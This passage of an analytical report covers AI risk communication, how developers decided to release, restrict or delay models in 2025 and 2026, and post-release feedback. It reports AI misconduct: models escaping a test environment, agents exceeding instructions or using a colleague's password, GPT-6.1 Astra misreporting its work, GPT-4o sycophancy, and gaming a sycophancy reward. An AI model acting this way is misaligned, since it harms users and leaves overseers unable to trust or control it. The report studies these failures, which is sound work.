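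These experiments didn't test executives reading AI risk reports, and an executive can ask the analyst what a word means. The advice to give numbers probably still applies, since people disagree about what probability words mean in medicine, intelligence and avalanche forecasting. The pricing effect is less certain to apply, because Bodenberger and Thommes found no clear difference for low probabilities, which are the main subject of reports on catastrophic risk.

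For low probabilities, misreading is the bigger danger. In the same experiment, "exceptionally unlikely" was supposed to mean at most 1%, but the median reader took it to mean 5%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews studies in which people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. If a developer calls a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests "rare", such a reader would overestimate its rate 10,000-fold. Standard phrases are also too coarse for these risks. The US intelligence scale's phrase for the lowest probabilities, "almost no chance", would cover both the 0.3% and the 1.5% that biosecurity experts gave for a large epidemic under different conditions.

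Analysts should give the number first and add a word such as "unlikely" only if it helps. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which people who read "20% chance (unlikely)" erred about equally in both directions. When "unlikely" came first, more people thought of outcomes at the extreme end of the range.

Readers can notice an analyst's overconfidence more easily in a number than in a phrase such as "very unlikely". Some analysts object that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. The concern is reasonable, since *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident, but putting the guess into words doesn't remove the overconfidence. A Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its verbal probabilities from 2004 to 2011. Wintle and colleagues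 report that its analysts resisted at first but got used to the practice, which also drew more attention to their judgements. A developer can do the same, provided it gives a range and states whether the number comes from data or judgement.

### A one-page decision note

A manager with ten minutes needs the result in a form they can use to decide. The example below uses the trial's results, but the developer, threshold and dissenter are invented. In February 2026, the developer is deciding whether to switch off its new model's biology filters for university researchers.

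| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Choice and advice | Keep the filters or switch them off for universities. Advice: keep them |
| Threshold | Switch them off only if the evidence rules out a doubling of beginners' success |
| Estimate and range | Beginners are 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence with language models (95% interval 0.7 to 2.35) |
| System tested | Mid-2025 models without filters, used by beginners in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody has tested the new model this way |
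| Strongest contrary evidence | Fewer people finished with language models (4 of 77) than without (5 of 76) |
| Dissent | The head of biology would switch the filters off now, because they block legitimate research |
| What would change the advice | A trial of current models whose interval ends below 2 |
| Expires | 31 August 2026, or when the next model is ready, if that is sooner |

The best estimate is well below the threshold, but the advice depends on the upper end of the interval, which is above it. A manager who saw only "1.3 times" might reasonably make the opposite decision. The entry on what would change the advice also shows how much evidence is missing. If language models made no difference and 6.6% of each group finished, a trial would need about 230 people per group, three times as many as in the actual trial, for the upper end of an interval centred on no effect to fall below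 2.

Contrary evidence and dissent need separate entries because people can accept the same evidence and still disagree. The head of biology may agree that a doubling is possible but think the harm to research matters more. Ideally, the dissenter writes the dissent entry, since someone who disagrees with an argument often summarises it poorly. The expiry date stops a result about mid-2025 models from supporting decisions about much later ones.

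The website built by Reuel and colleagues has a shorter summary of what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. This is a good starting point for an analyst, but a summary for the general public can't include the choice, threshold or expiry date, which depend on the organisation using it. The main caveat belongs on the page itself, because many readers won't follow a link.

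### Simplified ratings

Ratings such as Amsterdam's five levels or traffic-light colours let people without statistical training use test results, and help anyone who has to sort through dozens of models. But very different results can receive the same rating. Suppose a developer marks a trial green whenever it finds no significant difference. A huge trial with an interval from 0.9 to 1.1 would be green, and so would the laboratory trial, with its interval from 0.24 to 2.62, even though only the first comes close to ruling out a large effect. If the developer instead used green only when the whole interval lay below a doubling, the laboratory trial would not be green.

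Reuel and colleagues show readers what information is missing instead of giving grades, which could hide a poorly documented test. Busy readers must then judge for themselves how much each gap matters. An organisation with a specific decision to make can do better by using ratings and setting the boundaries between them where its action would change.

For the city's letters, green could mean sending replies unreviewed, amber could mean having staff review them, and red could mean not using the model. The result of the test on 400 letters would then be "amber, possibly green", because its interval includes the break-even rate for review but is entirely below the limit for using the model.

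## How developers decide to release, restrict or delay a model

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of applying the company's safety policy. Anthropic's procedure is the easiest to examine because, as GovAI observed in early 2026, no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way.

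### Who prepares the case, objects and signs

Anthropic's policy builds the procedure around Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months:

1. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the comments, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.
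4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

Anthropic doesn't time the reports to model releases. But if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual training and release decisions.

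The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the two signatories have made it. But they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already create. This exception is sensible because the added risk can look small when rivals sell similar models, however high the total risk is, and a company under pressure will find that argument tempting.

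Employees can object by commenting on the draft or by reporting a breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. But the policy doesn't let any of these employees block a release, and it doesn't specify what happens if the two signatories disagree.

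Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The first condition now seems to apply, since the company told investors in November that it had met that threshold. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their view of the reasoning, the evidence and the redactions. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve their selection. The trust can also request a review, though that one may be private and cover only part of the report.

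However, reviewers comment after the signatories have already decided. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Their criticism can improve the next decision or embarrass the company into reversing the last one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, which would be better, but the chief executive would still have signed by then.

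The public doesn't see the internal comments or the signatories' reasons for overruling them. It knows even less about OpenAI, where an internal advisory group judges the safeguards and management decides. The press has quoted OpenAI on its latest decisions, but in those quotes OpenAI doesn't say whether the group and management agreed.

### Decisions about internal use

A model can cause harm before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as it exists. Developers also use new models to help build and test the next ones, so a misaligned model might corrupt its successors or the evidence about their safety.

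Anthropic must cover an internal model in a Risk Report if the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. This includes any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it has such a model. Outsiders may therefore not learn about the model for a month, or for longer if the company is slow to make that determination. If Anthropic deploys a model between two reports, it explains the decision in the next report and assesses whether it still looks reasonable.

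Anthropic also limits internal use of a new model by waiting 14 days before it may help build the next one. The wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that safety work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Two weeks should be enough to notice problems that appear quickly, but is hardly enough for a test like the laboratory trial of beginners, which ran for eight weeks.

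Amodei wants the law to go further and require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they start training a frontier model or using it internally (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The main decision would then come earlier, when stopping is much easier because the company has not yet paid for the training or promised anyone the model.

### Five decisions compared

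The table applies the same questions to five decisions from 2025 and 2026.

| Decision | What the developer found | Criterion | What stayed uncertain | Choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It could not rule out serious help with chemical or biological weapons | Published threshold | Whether the model had reached the threshold | Release with stronger safeguards | Strict biology filters, which rivals use as a selling point |
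| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong ability to exploit software flaws | Judgement, with no published cyber threshold | How soon rivals would catch up | Access for a few cyber-defence partners | Part of a lead of several months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical ability in cybersecurity | Published threshold | How well the restrictions would hold | Release with restricted cyber functions | Unknown |
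| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Shortcomings in staying within scope and reporting its work | Internal "bar" | How often it would fail in real use | No public release | Unknown |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident, but a need for better security and alignment | New internal standard | Whether the model would have been dangerous without the delay | Later start of training | At least six weeks |

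Only two of the five decisions applied a published threshold. In the other three, the companies restricted or delayed a model for reasons that outsiders couldn't have predicted from the published thresholds and can't check now. This flexibility led to more caution in these cases, but a company could as easily use it to dismiss a worrying result.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them. GovAI points out that the policy then in force gave the company a reason to avoid concluding that a model had reached a threshold, because that conclusion could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Treating an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold reduces this incentive.

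Anthropic did make the security standard easier to meet in the same month, dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders on 14 May 2025. It argued that this kind of weapons risk involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change well before it first had to meet the standard.

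Anthropic did not base the Mythos decision on a threshold. GovAI notes that version 3 of the policy, which took effect two months earlier, dropped its references to cyber operations. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and kept them from the general public until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei says the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software.

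The restriction could therefore give defenders only a few months. How much that helped depends on how many flaws the partners found and repaired before attackers had a similar model. Limited access suits cybersecurity better than biology, because a company that finds a flaw in its own software can often fix it before anyone exploits it, whereas developing a new vaccine takes far longer.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that holding models back may leave society worse off if their abilities later reach the public in one jump, because people can't prepare for abilities they haven't seen. The post also considers always keeping public models behind internal ones so that defenders stay ahead, but says this would take discipline and be quite expensive.

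OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, whereas Anthropic had restricted the whole of Mythos. OpenAI's approach takes much less away from ordinary customers, but anyone who gets past the filters has the complete ability. An attacker who wanted to use Mythos in April first had to get access to the model.

### Scope and persistence in GPT-6.1 Astra

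OpenAI then decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it tells users what it has done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The new model was less lazy than its predecessors.

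Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report, but the agent doesn't have permission to open one of the files. A lazy agent stops or leaves out the missing figures. A persistent one looks for another way to get them, such as from an older copy in a folder it is allowed to use. An agent that is too persistent finds a colleague's password and logs in with it. The same training that teaches a model to look for the older copy may also make it more willing to use the password.

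In an invented comparison, the old version abandons 100 of every 1,000 tasks and oversteps its authority in 2. The new one abandons 40 and oversteps in 5. It completes 60 more tasks at the price of 3 more oversteps, so it is the better model only if an overstep costs less than

$$\frac{60}{3} = 20$$

abandoned tasks. That might be true if the agent merely reads a public web page it had no instructions to visit. It is certainly false if the agent breaks into another company. An average over such different events is of little use, and a developer would do better to set a strict limit on serious oversteps and make the trade-off only for minor ones.

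Poor reporting makes overstepping worse. If an agent uses a colleague's password but tells the user only that the report is finished, the user won't know to change the password and warn the colleague.

OpenAI could, in principle, have released the model only for settings where it can't reach anything sensitive. In its quoted remarks, OpenAI doesn't say whether it considered this, how often the model overstepped or what standard a model must meet for release. The decision itself is also unclear, since CBS News reports that OpenAI chose not to release the model, while Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, calls it a delay. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after some of its agents exceeded their instructions, so a release then would have been hard to defend whatever the test results.

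### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Press accounts also differ on what Anthropic announced on 30 November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a public release, while WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes a delay to training. In his essay, Amodei reports three separate steps:

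- Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers.
- It delayed the full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

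The six weeks apply only to pretraining. Scripps News gets this right and keeps the training delay apart from the pause in releases.

Anthropic also had different reasons for delaying training and pausing releases. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls the delay proactive and explains that the next generation needs better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. Anthropic paused releases after an assessment found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, so not everything it announced that day was a precaution.

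Anthropic has used the time to set up restricted computing clusters, which make model weights harder to steal, and to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports that the company has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without knowing how serious the issues were, outsiders can't tell whether the high number is a reason for the delay or a result of thorough searching.

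Some readers doubt that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used its computers for later training stages anyway. Smaller research projects also continue during the delay. Moving over 100 people is harder to explain as routine. A company could settle such doubts by giving an outside evaluator its training schedule in advance. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, so the company has not promised to repeat them.

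### Harms that nobody observed

Nobody knows whether any of these five decisions prevented a disaster. Suppose limiting access to a model cuts the chance of a severe attack from 2% to 1%. Even with unlimited access, 98% of releases would not lead to one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 2,300 comparable releases with limited access and another 2,300 with unlimited access.

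A company that delays a model can count the weeks and customers it lost, but it has little evidence of any harm the delay prevented. Its managers may therefore come to see restraint only as a loss. The same lack of evidence lets a company that wants credit claim that any delay made the world safer, because nobody can prove the claim wrong.

The five decisions are also weak evidence of how developers usually behave. They became well known because a company held something back, and the public is much less likely to hear about a decision to go ahead over the objections of the head of security. They don't show that caution was right each time either, because some legitimate users went without a useful tool and the feared attack might never have happened.

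A developer can make part of a decision to delay testable by writing down beforehand what the extra time should achieve. For instance, the goal might be that skilled red-teamers need 40 hours to get past the filters instead of 10. When the delay ends, the developer can publish the result. This would show whether it used the time as planned, but not how much harm the delay prevented.

### Commercial pressure and self-assessment

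The chief executive who approves a risk assessment also answers to investors for revenue. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and announced its delays 11 days later. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't react badly at first. One day's trading isn't enough to explain the rise, and investors may be less patient if a rival releases a better model while Anthropic waits.

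The pressure not to delay a release comes mainly from how close competitors are. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. Amodei believes the delay had "real commercial consequences" but also shaped the company's culture.

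Under such pressure, it matters who judges the tests. GovAI objects that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. METR found that Anthropic's August report understated how much the company's progress had accelerated, which suggests that self-assessment is a problem in practice, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

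Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says that Anthropic and OpenAI have both withheld some of the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that a law could define risk reports in a way that makes them hard for an unwilling company to game. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

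As a modest remedy, GovAI proposes requiring the board's approval before a company deploys any model above a certain capability level. Directors also care about revenue, but they aren't responsible for meeting a launch date. Their approval would help more if they had an outside review when they voted.

### Whether restraint should depend on rivals

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley puts rough numbers on Anthropic's argument that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. In his example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the careful company stays in front and a 60% chance if another company does, so stopping alone lowers the chance by 20 percentage points.

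The answer changes if others might follow. Suppose the chance of a good outcome rises to 90% when every leading company stops, and let *q* be the probability that one company's stop persuades the rest. Stopping is the better choice if

$$0.9q + 0.6(1-q) > 0.8, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Few people would give a voluntary stop such good odds. A short delay is easier to justify, because the company probably keeps its place and gains time to make its own model safer. If the delay raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 83% as long as the company stays in front, it is worthwhile without any response from rivals, provided that the risk *x* of losing the lead satisfies

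$$0.83(1-x) + 0.6x > 0.8, \quad \text{that is, when } x < 13\%.$$

The calculation depends on the company's belief that it is the careful one. Each of its rivals can make the same calculation about itself, and then nobody stops, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. GovAI accepts that this collective action problem is real. The problem is also a reason to distrust the 80% and 60% estimates, since each company would be making them about itself.

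Some evidence suggests that when one developer restrains itself, others follow. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Amodei says recruitment can help spread safety practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field.

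However, safety practices spread more easily when developers give up little to adopt them. Adopting a framework or giving an evaluator a desk is a small sacrifice compared with losing six weeks of lead, and Amodei's examples don't show that rivals copy sacrifices that large. thezvi adds that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He argues that this is a bad trade if the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate.

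GovAI's analysis of the policy change shows that the old promise to pause may have constrained Anthropic very little. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. In GovAI's view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used this exception, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI prefers the last option, because a company that wants to use the exception has an incentive to argue that its model adds little risk even when it adds a lot.

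The researchers were still concerned about losing the promise to pause. A company that had made that promise publicly would have risked its reputation by releasing a dangerous model. An actual pause would also have shown governments that the danger was serious in a way that a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report can't.

Dropping the promise also changed what Anthropic does by default when it doesn't know what rivals are doing. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions about competitors apply, and in those cases the new default is to go ahead.

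Developers can reduce this problem by making their less demanding commitments unconditional. GovAI suggests minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval for the most capable models, neither of which would make a company fall behind its rivals. Making a commitment depend on rivals' actions makes the most sense for longer pauses, where a law would do more than any company's promise. GovAI criticised Anthropic in early 2026 for doing less to promote regulation than its own reasoning required. Amodei's November proposal, which would let regulators block dangerous models from any frontier developer, largely answers that criticism. Until such a law exists, a developer that makes its restraint conditional should at least state what evidence about its rivals would make it stop, and let an outside evaluator judge whether that evidence exists.

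## Using feedback after release to revise the decision

A developer that releases a model, or a city that uses one to draft letters, acts on predictions. Once the model is in use, they can gather evidence about whether those predictions were right. Residents complain, reviewers correct drafts, and suppliers compare new versions with old ones. Much of this evidence comes only from people who chose to respond, so the city should ask who is missing from it before changing its decision.

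### What each source can show

| Source | What it can show | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as thumbs up or down | Whether users like an answer when they read it | Users who don't rate, and other people whom the answer affects |
| Complaints | Errors that upset someone enough to write in | Residents who don't notice the error or don't know how to complain |
| Audits of sampled outputs | How often errors occur, whoever they affect | Failures too rare for the sample, and errors the auditor can't recognise |
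| Usage data | Whether people keep using the model, and for what | Their reasons, and anyone who has no choice |
| Incident reports | How a serious failure came about | Failures that nobody recognised or wanted to report |
| Comparison tests between versions | Which version does better on the chosen measure | Effects that nobody measured or that appear later |

Only the audit gives the city an error rate directly, because the city picks the letters at random. To estimate errors from complaints, the city has to guess what share of wrong replies lead to a complaint, and that share differs between residents. Suppose 30 wrong replies go out in a month, six of them to residents who read little Dutch. If 2% of wrong replies to those residents lead to a complaint, and 12% of the others do, the city can expect 3 complaints. If wrong replies to residents who read little Dutch then rise from 6 to 24,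 the city can still expect only about 3.4 complaints.

Usage data can be just as hard to interpret. If staff send more drafts unchanged, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely. Ratings can't reveal unequal treatment, because users see only the answers they receive.

Developers get far more feedback than a city but can still miss a problem. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened the answers from Anthropic's model Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.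 A deployer that notices worse answers can therefore help by sending the developer the failed examples.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It was clearly more sycophantic than the previous version, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

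Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it.

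The testers were uneasy about the update, but the numbers were favorable, and OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI had also used user ratings in training. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

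OpenAI trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up ratings from users, then judged it by an A/B test whose usual measures include those ratings. The test was a weak check on the training because both favored answers that pleased users at the time.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

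OpenAI then changed its launch rules to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, run a trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and describe known limitations even for small updates.

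The new rule is better than the old practice, but a tester's unease can be mistaken. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers objected, or how often similar remarks had turned out to be unfounded. A developer could check a vague concern by asking the tester for examples, writing a hundred similar prompts, and having other people compare the two versions without knowing which is which. That might take only a few days.

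### Why people like answers that mislead them

Later research suggests that a larger A/B test would not have solved the problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, that compared sycophantic replies with more critical ones. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

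In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher. These replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. That person doesn't rate the reply, even though it may affect whether they receive an apology.

The experiments measured the intentions of people in the United States shortly after they read or chatted, not their actions. They still show that people can prefer answers that worsen their judgement. More ratings would measure that preference more precisely but would not reveal the harm. Ratings are more useful for finding faults because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

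### What twelve complaints mean

Suppose the city sends 10,000 reviewed replies a month. If 1.5% of the drafts contain errors, 150 are wrong, and if reviewers catch 80% of those, 30 wrong replies go out. If one in ten people who receive a wrong reply complains, the city would expect 3 complaints a month, but one month it receives 12.

This is very unlikely to be chance. If the expected number is still 3, a month with 12 or more complaints should occur about once in 14,000 months. If one recipient in ten still complains, 12 complaints imply about 120 wrong replies. There are two simple explanations:

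$$10{,}000 \times 6\% \times 20\% = 120 \quad\text{or}\quad 10{,}000 \times 1.5\% \times 80\% = 120.$$

Either the model's error rate has risen to 6%, or the reviewers now catch only 20% of errors. In both cases, the average gain per reply falls from 1.90 to 0.10 euros, based on the city's earlier cost figures. If half the errors are wrong deadlines, 0.6% of posted replies now contain a wrong deadline, which is three times the city's limit.

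If the model has become worse, the city should return to the previous version and must not drop review, because it would lose 8 euros on each unreviewed letter. If the reviewers have become careless, changing the model won't help. On costs alone, the city would then gain more by dropping review (1.00 euro a reply) than by paying for review that barely works, but it would exceed the limit on wrong deadlines by even more. It should find out why reviewers miss errors. They may have too many letters or have come to trust the drafts.

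The city can audit 400 drafts before review to check whether the model has become worse. It should find about 24 errors if the model has become worse and about 6 if it hasn't. Checking only posted letters wouldn't help, because about 1.2% of them would be wrong in either case.

A third possibility is that residents have become more likely to complain, for instance because the city put a complaint form on its website. Thirty wrong replies would produce 12 complaints if four in ten recipients complained instead of one in ten. The audit of drafts would again find about 6 errors, so before blaming the reviewers, the city should also plant errors in drafts and check how many they catch.

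### Releasing in stages

The city would have risked less by starting with 1,000 permit replies a month and adding other ordinary letters later. But at that volume it can expect only 3 wrong replies and 0.3 complaints a month. The city therefore needs audits more at smaller stages, where a month without complaints is almost no evidence that the replies are accurate.

It can set the rules before the first stage begins. Based on 400 drafts from the month's post, the city would

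- expand if at most 15 contain an error, because the whole 95% interval then lies below the 6.25% limit for using the model;
- hold at the current stage and look for the cause if 16 to 25 do; and
- withdraw the model if 26 or more do, because the measured rate is then above the limit.

The deployment should also not expand if more than four drafts give a wrong deadline. Reviewers miss a fifth of errors, so wrong deadlines in posted replies would probably exceed the limit of one in 500. Even one severe failure, such as revealing one resident's data to another, should lead to withdrawal.

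The city needs stronger evidence to expand than to withdraw because it can easily reverse a withdrawal, provided it still has staff who can write the letters. If it has moved them all to other work, it cannot follow the third rule.

OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was also a stage before a wider release, but it did not prevent that release, because users liked the behaviour that caused the problem. Releasing to a small group first limits the harm only if the developer measures the failure that occurs.

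Each check may produce a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with the number of checks. The table assumes that complaints arrive independently, with 3 expected in a normal month.

| Complaints that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of noticing in one month if wrong replies double | Chance if they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 65% | 55% | 98% |
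| 8 or more | 13% | 26% | 91% |
| 10 or more | 1% | 8% | 76% |

If the city withdrew the model at 6 complaints, it would probably do so within a year for no reason, but if it waited for 10, it would usually miss a doubling. At 6 complaints, the city could instead start an audit, which takes a few days' work, and withdraw the model only if the audit or a severe incident justifies it.

Repeated audits, like repeated tests before launch, can let a poor system pass by luck. The rules should therefore set how many audits count towards expansion and require a second good result after a failed audit.

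False alarms may be more common in real use than in the table. Williams and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior and found that the typical variation within one model's deployment was greater than the typical change from one model to the next. System-prompt updates and other adjustments may explain part of the variation within a deployment. A developer that assumes a constant normal rate of misbehavior will often mistake ordinary variation for a change in the model.

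### Comparing predictions with use

A developer can learn most from a release if it predicts the failure rates beforehand and measures them the same way afterwards. OpenAI does this with the simulation described earlier. Its predictions were usually close, but it badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that better engineering could prevent the worst errors, though only predictions for later models can confirm it.

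The simulation did best on behaviours whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. For these, its estimate of the new rate was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases, compared with only 3 of 9 for the other behaviours. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change this much, so a developer that sees a predicted increase can't tell from these figures alone whether the increase is real.

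OpenAI excluded from the study Enterprise accounts, API customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let their data be used to improve models. The city would fall into at least one of these groups, so the published error rates may not apply to its letters.

Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI researchers instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from these chats were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. But for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. An outside auditor could use public chats to check ordinary conversations, but would need newer data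 to check an agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy results from both offline evaluation and early A/B tests. The offline score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In the A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The similar reductions are encouraging, but these were preliminary results, and OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model can learn to score well on such a measure while still misleading people in ways the measure doesn't capture.

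User feedback can show that a decline that looked minor in testing matters in practice. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from "high" to "medium" to shorten long waits. Internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests may have been accurate about most tasks, but a small average loss can be concentrated in a few difficult tasks that users care about more.

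### Revising tests, requirements and thresholds

Each finding after release should lead to a specific change. If residents complain about a reply that is correct but incomprehensible, the city has found a missing requirement and can add a limit on such replies. If the model confuses two types of permit, the city can add the letters it got wrong to a test set of known problems that every new version must pass. The city should keep this set separate from its random sample, because a version that handles the old problems may have new ones.

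Feedback can also change the thresholds. Suppose the city learns from a year of complaints that a wrong reply costs 260 euros, not 200. Review would then be worth its cost at error rates above 0.72%, down from 0.94%, and the city should stop using the model at 4.8% rather than 6.25%. It would apply the new thresholds from the next test onwards and record the reason for the change, as it had agreed to do.

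Developers sometimes need outside knowledge before they can write a test for a problem found after release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it considered emotional dependency and distress hard to measure because they were important but seemed rare. It then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released in October 2025. OpenAI reports in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The experts' definition of a good response matters at least as much as the size of that reduction.

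### When a model changes or disappears

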